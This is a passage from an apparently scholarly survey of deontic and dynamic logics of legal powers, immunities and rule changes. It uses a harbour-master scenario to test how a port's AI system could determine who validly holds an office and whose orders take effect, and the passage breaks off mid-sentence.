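Dong and Roy first define a power over a legal position T as having some act a such that ⟨a⟩T, meaning that T can hold after a. This is too broad. After John confirms the violation, drivers who park still have a duty to display a permit, so he would have a "power" over a duty that his act doesn't affect. The matching definition of immunity is worse. It requires only that no act result in T, so if everything Ana could do ended the auditor's claim to the job, the auditor would count as immune regarding that claim.

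Their second definition compares the position before and after the act:

- Someone has a power to establish T if T does not hold now and ⟨a⟩T is true for some act a of theirs.
- Someone has a power to cancel T if T holds now and ⟨a⟩¬T is true for some act a of theirs.
- There is an immunity regarding T if T holds now and [a]T is true for every act a of the other person.

This supplies what Markovich's formula for disability lacked in test 5, because no act in Ana's model removes the auditor's claim to the job. The position can also hold between two parties other than Ana, so she can change what captains owe the port authority.

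At 1 pm the formula [c1]T is true for any T, because Ana can no longer perform c1. An AI system that took [c1]T to mean "Ana's signature brings about T" would conclude that she had unlimited power just after she lost it. The formula ⟨c1⟩T avoids this error because it is false whenever she cannot perform c1.

In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Shuge Rong and Yifeng Ding note that Dong and Roy's definition of power relies on a fixed list of acts, so it can express only that someone has a power in a given model, not that they have it outright. If a clerk forgot to list dismissal among Ana's acts, all the port's staff would appear to be immune from it.

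The main technical result is that every formula with an update operator is equivalent to one without. Let h be "Ana is harbour master" and k "the port is closed". For simplicity, let c be a single act with precondition h that makes k true. Dong and Roy's axiom for simple facts is:

[c]k ↔ (precondition of c → what c makes of k)

From this and their axiom for negation, it follows that:

⟨c⟩k ↔ h

In other words, "Ana can close the port" is equivalent to "Ana is harbour master". An AI system could therefore work out what a notice would do by checking its current records. Similar axioms move the operator past "and", past "not" and into statements about rankings, until only simple facts remain. Together with axioms for the static part, they are sound and complete, so the provable formulas are exactly those true in all the models. The reduction for duties is much longer, and Dong and Roy concede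 that it gives little insight into how powers relate to duties.

### Spending 600 euros on a 500-euro budget

Under German law, an agent's power can extend beyond the agent's permission. Suppose i hires j to buy supplies and tells j to spend no more than 500 euros, but j spends 600 at a shop. The sale is valid, so i owns the goods and owes the shop 600 euros, although j has broken the contract with i. The law protects the shop by separating j's power of representation from i's instructions, but this protection lapses if the shop colluded with j or should have known about the limit.

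In Dong and Roy's model, the sale reverses the ranking of situations, so that i now owes the money. Since i owed nothing before the sale, j had a power to establish the debt. Test 4 has the same structure, with the captains in the shop's place.

Their operators describe what an act does but not whether someone may do it. For that they add a marker V, meaning "there is a violation", and define an act a as permissible if ⟨a⟩¬V. They then stipulate that V is true after the sale. This keeps power and permission separate, but the modeller has to enter the violation by hand because the model doesn't derive it from the spending limit.

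The definition also misclassifies void acts. If nobody can perform a, then ⟨a⟩¬V is false, and a counts as impermissible. Ana's afternoon notice in test 2 would therefore be impermissible just because it is void, even if nobody had forbidden her to sign it. An AI system that reports breaches would do better to use ⟨a⟩V, which is true only if someone can perform the act and it results in a violation.

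### Flipping facts and claims

*Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic* (Van Eijck and Ju, 2016) uses tables instead of rankings. One table lists the facts that each agent can flip from true to false or back. Another table lists claims, which entitle one agent to have a second agent flip a fact or leave it unchanged. Exercising a legal power changes an entry in the table of claims.

Their language is based on propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs, so it can combine acts into sequences and choices. An agent is permitted to do α and then β if it is permitted to do α now and, after α, is permitted to do β. Their example is buying a train ticket and then boarding the train. A captain might have permission to pay the harbour dues and then enter, but not to enter before paying.

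They also distinguish having a duty from knowing about it. Anne, a doctor, has a duty to help Bob, who is having a heart attack, but she doesn't know this until someone tells her that he is ill. An AI system that hasn't heard about Ben's appointment is in a similar position after noon on 1 June, because its principal has changed. The logic in *I Would If I Could* (2026) can express a sequence of grants and withdrawals of agents' actions in one formula, and it also tracks what the agents learn from each. However, it concerns what agents are able to do, which may not match their legal powers.

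Van Eijck and Ju prove their axioms sound and complete, but they call their model "a gross oversimplification" because it has no flow of time. An agent must fulfil every duty at the next step. The language also cannot express repetition, such as "do this any number of times", and they leave open whether the axioms would still be complete if it were added.

The larger problem for an office is that every agent in the model can impose new duties on others, though nobody can change the claims that others hold against them. A deckhand could therefore close the port to captains. The captains would also owe the new duty to the person who imposed it, which is a problem if that person is Ana, who is about to leave.

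The journal version, *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024), by van Eijck, Ju and Xu, adds a function that specifies each agent's powers. This at least lets a modeller distinguish Ana from the deckhand. It too has a sound and complete set of axioms.

### How long does a duty last?

Rong and Ding build time into the language. They write [i] for "i sees to it that", Oᵢ for "i ought to see to it that" and X for "at the next moment". The symbol □ means "however things develop from here", and ◊ means "on at least one possible development". With c for a captain and "out" for "the ship stays out", Ana's power to close the port becomes:

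◊[Ana]X O_c(out)

That is, Ana could now do something to ensure that, at the next moment, the captain ought to stay out. The X is essential because nobody in these models can change what anyone ought to do at the present moment. Rong and Ding acknowledge that using a single X is somewhat arbitrary. Giving a notice that took effect two moments later would also exercise a power, but the formula would need two Xs.

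This formula has the trouble with physical possibility that came up in test 2. Rong and Ding therefore offer a second one, in which G means "now and at all later times":

□G([a]φ → Xψ)

Suppose φ is "a closing notice is signed" and ψ is the captain's duty. The formula "whenever a does φ, ψ holds next" is then false of Ana even at 11 am, because she can still sign notices after noon, when they have no effect. One could add "Ana is harbour master" to the condition, but then the matching formula for the deckhand is also true, since the deckhand's signature would close the port if the deckhand were harbour master. The amended formula expresses a rule about the office, and an AI system would still have to check who holds it.

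The logic is better at lasting duties. Rong and Ding's example is a borrower who has to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. If r means "the harbour master has reopened the port", Ana's open-ended notice in test 1 can be written as:

U(r, O_c(out))

Under this formula, the captain ought to stay out until the port reopens (r). The formula doesn't name Ana, so it doesn't change when Ben takes over. Its only flaw is that "until" implies that the port will eventually reopen, which an open-ended notice doesn't guarantee. The language can also define a weaker "until" without this implication.

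However, the modeller has to assert that the notice creates this lasting duty. Rong and Ding say that their logic has no account of how norms persist or lapse. They think such an account would need tokens for rights, which agents would keep by default and could transfer, and they suggest Petri nets, the diagrams that Sileno and his co-authors used.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete and that the logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can settle whether any given formula could be true. The procedure could be very slow, because the models it searches for a formula of length n can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. They call this a very rough upper bound and expect that a better one is possible.

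### What happens after a breach?

Chisholm's puzzle was about what Ana ought to do if she fails to keep the port open. Dong, van der Torre and Yu (2025) ask instead what rights other people acquire when someone breaks a duty. The main example in their paper, *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, is a town that pays late for work on a park. Under one kind of contract, the contractor automatically acquires a claim to compensation. Under another, the contractor acquires only a power to recognise the breach, and the town owes no compensation until the contractor uses that power. The two sides could also revise the original duty, for instance by extending the deadline because of a budget freeze.

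Once the contractor recognises the breach, neither side can revise the duty in that case. If they revise it first, the town is immune from having the original delay treated as a breach.

The same could happen with berth fees at the port. Suppose a shipowner misses a payment on 30 May, and on 31 May Ana, as harbour master, agrees to an extension. Ben can't recognise the missed payment as a breach on 1 June, because the office has already used its power to revise the duty. An AI system that sends invoices would need a record of the extension, since the date of payment alone doesn't determine whether a late fee is due.

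Dong and colleagues leave the semantics to future work, and their formulas need some repair. One of their principles, ⟨V⟩[R]⊥ (where V is recognition, R is revision and ⊥ is a contradiction), should ensure that nobody can revise a duty after recognition. Read as a general law, it also implies that recognition is always possible. Another formula makes recognition impossible whenever there is an exception, such as the budget freeze, so the two together imply that exceptions never occur. Replacing the first principle with [V][R]⊥ would avoid this.

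### Rules for changing rules

All of these logics keep the rules about who has which power fixed while the model runs. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) lets those rules change. It names each rule and treats "this rule is active" as a fact that events can make true or false. Some counts-as rules are about these changes, such as "a majority vote in parliament counts as repealing a rule". A change can take effect in the past, present or future.

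An institution therefore moves from one state to the next as events happen, and from one version to the next as its rules change. Each version contains a complete history, recalculated under the amended rules.

In the simplest case, Ada and Bertrand can change the rules if both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They vote for a rule that anyone found guilty of an offence becomes a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty, and they vote to repeal the rule. The repeal fails because Bertrand is now a criminal, so the two have lost their power to change the rules as a result of using it properly.

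Retroactive changes are stranger. In another case, a parliament and a monarch can both change the rules:

1. Parliament adopts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white.
2. Someone builds a fence and acquires a duty to paint it.
3. The monarch repeals the rule with effect from the day it was adopted, and the duty disappears.
4. Parliament removes the monarch's power to repeal rules, with effect from the beginning. The monarch's repeal fails in the new version, and the duty to paint the fence returns.

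In a variant from King and colleagues' introduction, the monarch enacts the fence rule, and parliament cancels that rule by retroactively repealing the monarch's power. So retroactively taking away a power can revive a duty or remove one, depending on how someone had used the power.

Suppose in July somebody with power over the Port Act retroactively abolishes the mayor's power to appoint harbour masters. In this logic, the new version of June contains no valid appointment of Ben and none of his closures. The AI system shouldn't rewrite its log to match, because an auditor would need both versions to judge whether the system acted correctly. The earlier version records that Ben was harbour master under the rules in force when the system obeyed him.

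King and colleagues count a rule change as legal if an active rule provides for it and that rule's conditions still hold once the change has taken effect, including any effects on the past. Suppose parliament votes to abolish its own power to repeal rules, with effect from before the vote. If the vote succeeded, parliament would have lacked that power when it voted, so the vote has no effect. King and colleagues argue that their construction yields at least one consistent history, whatever the rules and events.

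A change to the rules can also succeed only in part. In a case based on British tax law, a government tries to replace one tax rule with an older one retroactively, but a human-rights rule forbids making past conduct criminal. The repeal of the current rule takes effect because it makes nobody a criminal, while the revival of the older rule fails. This leaves the country with no tax rule, which the government presumably did not intend. An AI system that updates a rulebook from a list of amendments could produce the same result unless the list specifies which changes depend on each other.

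The framework can't express an explicit ban on all retroactive changes, such as the one in the United States Constitution. It can only leave out any rule that would permit them. King and colleagues also leave a working computer implementation to future work.

### Test 6: can the mayor enlarge the office?

The mayor's decree giving Ana the power to dismiss the auditor would change the Port Act, so it works only if the mayor has the power to change the Act. The Act as described lets the mayor decide who is harbour master, but not what a harbour master can do. The decree is therefore void, the auditor keeps the immunity, and the AI system should leave the auditor's access in place if Ana sends another dismissal letter.

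Dong and Roy's operators show how an appointment differs from an enlargement. The mayor's power to appoint Ben can be written as:

⟨mayor appoints Ben⟩⟨Ben signs a closing notice⟩k

Ben's appointment as harbour master means he meets the precondition of an existing rule that lets harbour masters close the port. To give harbour masters more powers, the mayor would have to activate a new rule. In King and colleagues' framework, this requires an already active rule under which a mayoral decree counts as activating the new one.

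*Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) observes that logics of cooperation rarely discuss where an agent's powers come from, and it adds an action by which one agent gives another control of a variable. This action is a poor model of appointment, because the mayor gives Ana a power to close the port that the mayor may not have, and keeps the power to appoint. Modelling appointment this way could also mislead an AI system in test 6. Even if the mayor could personally dismiss the auditor, it wouldn't follow that the mayor could pass that power to Ana, since the Act specifically protects the auditor from the harbour master.

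A more determined mayor might try to supply the missing power first. Consider three documents, all with genuine signatures:

1. Decree A, signed by the mayor: "The mayor may amend the Port Act by decree."
2. Decree B, signed by the mayor: "The harbour master may dismiss the auditor."
3. A letter, signed by Ana: "I dismiss the auditor."

The letter is valid if decree B is, and decree B is valid if decree A is. But decree A is valid only if the mayor could already change the Act. The mayor could not, so decree A is void, and so are decree B and the letter. An AI system that checked only the latest decree would find a genuine document giving Ana the power she used, and would lock the auditor out. Going back one more step would add false reassurance, because decree A appears to confirm that decree B is valid.

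Backdating decree A would not help. King and colleagues build their histories from a starting point at which no rule has changed, so a rule that is not yet active can't authorize its own adoption.

The answer would be less clear if the Act had a clause allowing the mayor to "assign further powers to the harbour master". Decree B would then have some legal basis even without decree A. The system would have to determine whether that general clause overrides the specific protection for the auditor, and many lawyers would expect the specific protection to prevail.

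For each document, an AI system has to find the rule that lets its author make that kind of change, and check that the rule was in force at the time and has not since been repealed retroactively. It then has to check the authority of whoever made that rule in the same way. The search has to end at a rule the system accepts without a further source, and people who disagree about who holds an office may also disagree about which rule that is.

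## What can a logic say when it is disputed who holds the office?

In July 2025 two people had a claim to lead the federal prosecutor's office in New Jersey. President Trump's choice, Alina Habba, was about to finish a 120-day interim term. The ABA Journal reported that the state's federal judges declined to keep her on and appointed her first assistant, Desiree Grace, instead. The Justice Department responded by firing Grace. According to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Criminal Cases Paused After Challenge to Habba Authority*, the attorney general then gave Habba Grace's former post of first assistant, and a White House aide told Grace that the judges had lacked the authority to promote her. NJBIZ's *Habba replaced* reports that the judges counted Habba's interim term from 24 March, while the department counted it from 25 March.

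Test 7 puts the port's AI system in a similar position. Ben and a rival, Carla, each hold a signed decree of appointment. Ben tells the system to close the port, and Carla tells it to keep the port open.

Tracing each decree to its source, as in test 6, may end the dispute. If a private citizen signed Carla's decree, it is void. But suppose two people claim to be mayor and each signed one of the decrees. The system must then determine who is mayor. That depends on an election, which depends on an electoral law, which depends on the powers of the legislature that passed it. This chain has to end in something with no further source.

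### Where the chain of authority ends

Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), ended the chain with the rule of recognition, the test that a legal system's officials use to identify its law, for instance that whatever parliament enacts is law. Other rules are valid because they pass the test, but the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was the standard for measuring in metres, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct. The rule of recognition exists because officials use it and criticise colleagues who depart from it, while ordinary citizens need only obey the laws it identifies.

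Searle gave a more general answer in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A banknote is money because people collectively accept that such notes count as money, and institutional facts last only as long as people accept the rules behind them. In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, Raimo Tuomela adds that people must normally accept and commit to these things together, as members of a group, though it can be enough that some members do so.

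Both answers replace a legal question that never ends with a factual one that an AI system could investigate. But acceptance can be split, coerced or manufactured.

Hart discussed a split among officials in South Africa in the 1950s, where the courts and the legislature disagreed about what the legislature had the power to do. In such a case there may be no shared rule of recognition on the disputed point, and so no fact for the AI system to discover. It may also be unclear whose acceptance matters, because a person is an official only under the rules in dispute. For example, a deputy whom Carla appointed this morning will naturally accept her as harbour master, but the deputy is an official only if Carla holds that office.

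Coerced obedience is harder to classify, because Hart let officials accept the rule of recognition for almost any reason, including self-interest and habit. If Carla's friends bring guns to the port and the staff start taking her orders, the staff also have a self-interested reason. *Against acceptance theories of social norms* (2025) rejects the wider claim that a rule is a social norm only if the community generally accepts it. Even people who make that claim allow that a rule can shape behaviour without such acceptance, so an AI system could not infer from the staff's obedience alone that they accepted Carla.

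Manufactured acceptance matters most if AI systems do much of the official work. Acceptance is a fairly safe basis for deciding who holds the office when it takes hundreds of people, some of them stubborn. If software keeps the registers, pays the staff and runs the signals, whoever configures it can switch its "acceptance" from Ben to Carla overnight. Davidson and his co-authors saw this danger in replacing officials with loyal machines. An AI system that follows whomever the officials accept should therefore not count itself or other AI systems among those officials.

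### Two groups accept different harbour masters

In *The logic of acceptance*, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues built a formal system on the idea that an institution's facts and rules, including its counts-as rules, hold because its members, acting as members, accept them. Herzig and Lorini (2009) set out the logic and its axioms in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*. Acc(G, X) means that if the agents in group G function together as members of the town's institutions, they accept X. Acceptance differs from belief, since a lawyer can accept in court that a client is innocent while privately believing the opposite.

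With some simplification, the main principles are:

- **Consequences:** (Acc(G, X) ∧ Acc(G, X → Y)) → Acc(G, Y).
- **Inclusion:** if G functions together and accepts X, every smaller group within G accepts X too.
- **Unanimity:** G accepts that if each of its members accepts X, then X.
- **Publicity:** if G accepts X, every smaller group within G accepts that G accepts X. The same goes for what G does not accept.

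A group that is not functioning together counts as accepting everything, because the "if" condition in the definition is false. In the logic, Acc(G, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction, therefore means that G has stopped functioning as a group.

Suppose the port has three officials. The clerk and the signal keeper accept that Ben is harbour master, which we can write as b. The treasurer accepts that he isn't. All three still function together as officials of the town. The logic then rules out their jointly accepting Ben:

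1. Suppose the three together accept b.
2. By inclusion, the treasurer accepts b.
3. The treasurer also accepts ¬b, and therefore accepts a contradiction.
4. So the treasurer is not functioning as an official, which contradicts what we assumed.

The same argument, applied to the clerk, shows that the three don't jointly accept ¬b either. Herzig and Lorini's model of a parliament has the same pattern. Two members accept going to war, the third accepts not going, and all three together accept neither. If a fact about the town needs the acceptance of all its officials, then it is neither a fact that Ben is harbour master nor a fact that he isn't.

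If the officials stop functioning as a group, they count as accepting both that Ben is harbour master and that Carla is. This could happen with two rival port administrations. It would resemble one of Herzig and Lorini's examples, in which two people recognise each other as the owners of a property, two others recognise each other as owners of the same property, and neither pair recognises the other. An AI system that checked only whether the officials accept a person would accept both Ben and Carla, so it has to check first whether the officials form a functioning group.

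A court ruling may not reunite the town's officials. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (Herzig, de Lima and Lorini, 2009) adds announcements to the logic. An announcement removes the possibilities that conflict with it. If a court announces that Ben is not harbour master, the clerk and the signal keeper have no possibilities left, because Ben was harbour master in every possibility they accepted. In the logic, they no longer function as officials of the town. A further operator lets them change what they accept and function as officials again, but the logic does not require them to do so.

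### Can a leader or a majority break the tie?

The logic has an optional principle for leaders, under which the group accepts that whatever its leaders all accept is true. If the mayor is the leader and accepts Carla, the officials as a whole accept Carla. Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, show that this principle conflicts with inclusion whenever a member disagrees with the leaders. Since the whole group accepts Carla, inclusion implies that the clerk does too. But the clerk still accepts Ben, and so accepts a contradiction.

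Hakli and Negri trace the problem to two meanings of "accept". Before a decision, accepting Ben is rather like voting for him. Afterwards, accepting Carla means treating her as harbour master on duty, even if one voted against her. They recommend using a logic for only one meaning at a time or giving each meaning its own symbol. An AI system would need the same distinction in its records, because an official can consistently argue against Carla's appointment on Monday and process her orders on Tuesday. Even with this distinction, the leader principle does not help if the dispute is about who is mayor.

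Deciding by majority vote creates a different problem. Suppose that Carla's appointment is valid if and only if the real mayor signed her decree and the post was vacant at the time, and that three judges have to decide whether it is valid.

| | Did the real mayor sign? | Was the post vacant? | Is the appointment valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
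| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that both conditions are met and that the appointment is invalid. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Hakli and Negri suggest applying majority rule only to the questions that the group has decided to put to a vote. This restores consistency but gives whoever chooses the questions a good deal of influence. Carla is harbour master if the judges vote on the two conditions, but not if they vote directly on whether her appointment is valid.

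### The two decrees as conflicting rules

An AI system could instead reason from the decrees themselves, using rules that can defeat one another. Governatori and Rotolo describe a defeasible logic for institutions in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*. A theory in this logic contains facts, rules and a ranking of some rules above others. Some rules are strict and have no exceptions. The rest are defeasible, which means a contrary rule can block them.

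In their example, a company's finance department may delegate the preparation of invoices to the shipping department. Normally, an invoice is ready when a shipping clerk signs it, and the goods can go out. Under a higher-ranked rule for special orders, an invoice from shipping is not ready, so someone in finance has to sign it.

A conclusion X holds if it follows from the facts and the strict rules alone. It also holds if it meets three conditions:

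1. The facts and strict rules do not establish ¬X.
2. At least one rule for X applies, meaning that everything in its "if" part holds.
3. Every rule for ¬X either fails to apply or ranks below some rule for X that does apply.

For the port, the rules about Ben are:

- r1: the mayor signed a decree appointing Ben ⇒ Ben is harbour master.
- r2: the mayor signed a decree appointing Carla ⇒ Ben is not harbour master.

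Another pair of rules does the same for Carla. If the same mayor signed both decrees and Carla's is a day later, it is natural to rank the later decree above the earlier one. Then r2 beats r1, Ben is not harbour master, and by similar reasoning Carla is. The system therefore keeps the port open, which settles test 7.

If both decrees bear the same date, there may be nothing to rank them by, and then r1 and r2 block each other. The logic yields neither "Ben is harbour master" nor "Ben is not harbour master", and the same is true of Carla. Governatori and Rotolo also define a conclusion as having support if a chain of rules leads to it when all conflicts are ignored. Ben's and Carla's claims both have support and a deckhand's has none, so the system can distinguish a real dispute from a claim with no basis in the rules.

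The system could instead take its ranking from the two sides' lawyers. Suppose Ben's decree comes from the mayor and Carla's from the town council, and each side says that its own authority ranks higher. If the system enters both rankings, r1 beats r2 and r2 beats r1. By the conditions above, Ben then both is and is not harbour master. Governatori and Rotolo prove that their logic never adds a contradiction of its own, but only for theories whose rankings don't run in a circle. The logic also takes the ranking as given, so an argument about who may appoint a harbour master can become an argument about which rule ranks higher.

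The main practical advantage of Governatori and Rotolo's logic is speed. They prove that a computer can work out every conclusion of a theory in time proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the number of basic symbols and the number of agents. By contrast, the models in Rong and Ding's logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length of a formula. Governatori and Rotolo thought a prototype would need only a few hundred lines of Python. They did not cover the case in which someone uses a power to cancel the result of an earlier use, leaving it for later work, so for now a programmer would have to enter "the later decree wins" as a ranking.

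### A blocked claim still has consequences

Suppose the port was open before the dispute began. To represent the fact that things stay as they are until someone changes them, we can add two more rules, with r3 ranked above r4:

- r3: Ben is harbour master and signs a closing notice ⇒ the port is closed.
- r4: the port was open before ⇒ the port is not closed.

Since the logic can't establish that Ben is harbour master, r3 does not apply. Nothing else opposes r4, so the port is not closed. The doubt about Ben has led to a definite conclusion about the port, the one Carla wanted. If the port had been closed when the dispute began, the same reasoning would have kept it closed.

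So whoever benefits from the status quo gains by starting a dispute. Carla needs only a claim strong enough to block Ben's, even if it is no better than his. If r2 applied to any paper that looked like a mayoral decree, a competent forger could suspend the office of harbour master until the system detected the forgery. The rule should therefore require the mayor's actual signature, and the system should verify it before applying the rule.

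This also supports Davidson's warning about systems that do nothing during a power struggle. A designer could choose a variant of the logic in which doubt about who holds the office leaves the port's status undecided too. That would describe the law more accurately, but the signals would still have to show some status.

### When an act is valid although the title is not

Suppose instead that Ben gives up for the moment, Carla runs the port for six months, and a court then finds that her appointment was void from the start. On the account so far, she never had the powers of a harbour master. Every closure, permit and berth assignment she signed would be void, and captains who paid fees to her office might have to pay again.

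Courts avoid this with the de facto officer doctrine. Acts that someone performs "under the color of official title", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, are valid even if a defect in the appointment is discovered later. The main reason is to protect people who deal with the office and have no practical way to check whether its holder was validly appointed.

The defect can be mundane, as it was in *United States v. Royer*, a 1925 U.S. Supreme Court case about an army lieutenant. His commanding general had recommended him for promotion to major. He was told that the appointment had gone through, and he served as a major and drew a major's pay, but he had actually been appointed captain. The Court held that he had been a major de facto and that the government could not make him return the money.

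The de facto officer doctrine has limits. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the defendant had appealed to a Coast Guard court where two of the three judges were civilians appointed by the Transportation Department's general counsel. The Constitution required the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint them. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but upheld the conviction because the judges' acts were valid de facto. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Ryder was entitled to a remedy because he had challenged the appointments while his case was still before those judges.

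The extent of these limits is still disputed. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment criticises Judge Aileen Cannon for reading the doctrine too narrowly in her ruling on a special counsel's appointment. It argues that a narrow reading casts doubt on legitimate acts by officials with apparent authority.

For the port, the ordinary counts-as rule and a version of the doctrine look like this. As before, n is "the closing notice is signed", k is "the port is closed" and hm is the post of harbour master.

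- Ordinary rule: (holds(a, hm) ∧ E(a:hm, n)) ⇒c k
- De facto rule: (apparent(a, hm) ∧ E(a, n) ∧ ¬objected(x, a)) ⇒c closed-for(x)

Under the de facto rule, if a appears to be harbour master and signs a closing notice, the port is closed for captain x unless x objected to a's title in time. The rule can't use Pacheco's operator for acting in a role, E(a:hm, n), because that operator implies that a holds the role. The rule must also refer to x, because the same notice may bind a captain who relied on it but not one who challenged it.

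This complicates the principle that someone without a title has no power. Carla isn't harbour master, but since her signature counts as closing the port to most captains, she has the power to close it to them in Jones and Sergot's sense. One could reply that she has no such power and courts only treat her acts as if she did. The captains' duties are the same either way. But if an AI system described her as having the power, and took orders from anyone with the power to close the port, Carla would be its principal.

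It would do better to keep separate records of who holds the office and whose acts people may rely on. The doctrine protects the captains, but it gives Carla no right to stay in the post or to have the port's systems obey her. The model in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) leaves room for this distinction, because it uses power to assess whether an act was legitimate and does not separately determine whether an act without power has its intended effect.

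Unlike the captains, the AI system can read the register of decrees. And if it displays "closed by order of the harbour master" whenever Carla signs, it helps to create the appearance on which the captains rely. If it then obeyed her because she appeared to be harbour master, it would be relying partly on its own signals.

### Test 7: what can the system do in the meantime?

The de facto doctrine doesn't settle test 7 itself, because the U.S. Supreme Court in Royer's case described a de facto officer as someone in "unobstructed possession" of the office, and Ben and Carla are obstructing each other.

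Some instructions are safe to follow whoever holds the office. If a storm is coming and both Ben and Carla order the port to close, it is closed whichever of them is harbour master. This conclusion does not follow in Governatori and Rotolo's logic by itself, because deriving it would require proof that Ben is harbour master or proof that Carla is, and neither is available. In acceptance logic, by contrast, if the three officials function together and all accept that one of the two is harbour master, that both have signed and that the harbour master's notice closes the port, they also accept that the port is closed. A designer who uses defeasible rules can add a rule that gives effect to any order signed by every serious claimant.

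In test 7 the orders conflict, and no formal tool in this section determines which one prevails unless the rules already contain a priority. Someone with authority has to decide what happens until the dispute is over. American courts have recently differed on whether a disqualification should take effect during an appeal. In Nevada, a judge disqualified the acting head of the federal prosecutor's office, Sigal Chattah, from several cases but paused the ruling during the appeal. Hill (2026) reports in *Appeals court says Trump-appointed US attorney in Nevada can’t legally serve* that she was still in the office when an appeals court ruled against her in August 2026, and that she remained there afterward. In the same month, another appeals court found that a federal prosecutor in New York had been serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed the state's attorney general, according to CBS News' *Appeals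 court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026). The court refused to suspend his disqualification while the government sought a further appeal.

In the New York dispute, the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asks the Supreme Court whether someone who may not be the acting officer can still receive all of a vacant office's duties that the law allows others to perform. If so, a person could have nearly all the powers of an office without holding it even temporarily, and an AI system built around offices would need to recognise valid delegations as well as appointments. In November, Sheehan (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* that the Court might soon take up the Nevada dispute.

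The town could reduce the problem by amending the Port Act before anyone disputes the post. The Act could name a judge to rule within a day and a deputy to act until then, and it could limit the deputy to orders that are easy to reverse or necessary for safety. The AI system would rank that clause above both decrees. Ben and Carla would each have less to gain from prolonging the dispute, because neither could rely on the system to preserve the situation they preferred. The clause would fail if they also disputed who the judge was or didn't accept the Act, and the system would then have no other rule to apply.

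## Which computer systems already represent roles and institutional powers?

Someone would have to write the Port Act in a form that a computer can run before an AI system could apply a clause naming a judge and a deputy. Researchers have developed such forms since the 1990s, mostly for normative multi-agent systems. In these systems, software agents, sometimes alongside people, interact under explicit rules that they can break. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, quote a definition by Carmo and Jones that requires the rules to allow behaviour to "deviate from the ideal".

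Artikis and Sergot (2008) give software agents rules that the agents can break, instead of making forbidden acts impossible, because they have in mind "open" systems. In these systems, competing parties build the agents, and nobody can inspect how another party's agent works. Some agents will fail to follow the rules, and some will choose not to. For example, if shipping companies sent their own agents to book berths at a port, the port's rules would have to cover what happens after a breach.

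### Scripts, scenes and contracts

Electronic institutions regulate agents by controlling the messages they exchange. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (2005) lists four parts of such an institution. A dialogical framework defines the roles and the valid messages. Each scene, such as an auction, has its own script, and a performative structure links the scenes. Normative rules specify the consequences of agents' actions.

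Designers write the specification in an editor called ISLANDER. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents the software that runs it. AMELI sits between the agents and enforces the institution's rules, and it can run any institution that a designer has specified. A port could have a control-room scene in which only the harbour master can send the message "close". AMELI would then block Ana's message at 1 pm, which is the right result for test 2. But this protects the port only if every official act passes through the software. Ana could still pin a paper notice to the harbour wall, and captains would need to know whether it had any official force.

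Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, object that ISLANDER's scripts leave agents no room to decide anything for themselves. They also complain that many design methods don't distinguish a role from the agent who fills it. Their own framework, OMNI, builds on an earlier one called OperA and uses three models:

- The organisational model describes the roles and scenes without naming any agent.
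- The social model contains a contract for each agent that takes on a role.
- The interaction model contains the agreements that these agents reach with one another for a particular scene.

When Ana's contract ends and Ben's begins at noon on 1 June, only the social model of the port would have to change. This cleanly separates the office from its holder. However, an OMNI contract also fixes how the agent will fill the role, so two holders could agree to different terms. That suits conference organisers, one of the framework's examples, better than it suits a harbour master, whose powers come from the Act and are the same for Ana and Ben.

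MOISE+, another well-known organisation model, specifies which missions (sets of goals) the holder of each role may or must take on.

### What a system loses without powers

A MOISE+ role therefore comes with permissions and duties but no institutional powers. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, observe that work on open agent societies generally does not represent powers explicitly. Much software outside this field doesn't either. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* gives the example of XACML, a widely used language for specifying who can open which files. The same paper also describes Catala, a language for tax and benefits law, which represents a statute as a set of calculations and has no direct way to express permission or power.

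If a system represents power and permission separately, an act can fall into any of four classes:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **With the power** | Ana closes the port on an ordinary morning. | Ana closes it against the mayor's order (test 4). |
| **Without the power** | A deckhand writes a closing notice. | Ana signs a notice after leaving office, although the mayor has told her to stop. |

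A system that represents only permissions must treat the two forbidden notices alike. If it blocks both, the port wrongly stays open in test 4, and if it lets both take effect, a former harbour master can close the port. A programmer could fix either case with a special rule, but that rule would implicitly represent power.

Such a system also has trouble with appointments. It can record Ben's new permissions, but it can't represent the mayor's decree granting them as an exercise of power. It treats the appointment as an edit to a list, and its rules don't determine whose edits are valid.

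### Norm-governed societies

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt separate what agents can physically do, what they have the institutional power to do, what they may or must do, and what sanctions follow a breach. Their main example is a market in which a cartographer asks explorer agents to bid for the job of mapping a region. An explorer has the power to bid only if the cartographer has validly invited bids, the bid concerns a related task, the deadline has not passed, and the explorer has not already bid in that round. Any agent can at any time send a message that looks like a bid. In one run, an explorer sends one after the deadline, and the message changes nobody's powers.

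One version of the example uses the event calculus, a logic of events and their effects that Sergot developed with Robert Kowalski in the 1980s. Its central rule, slightly simplified, is:

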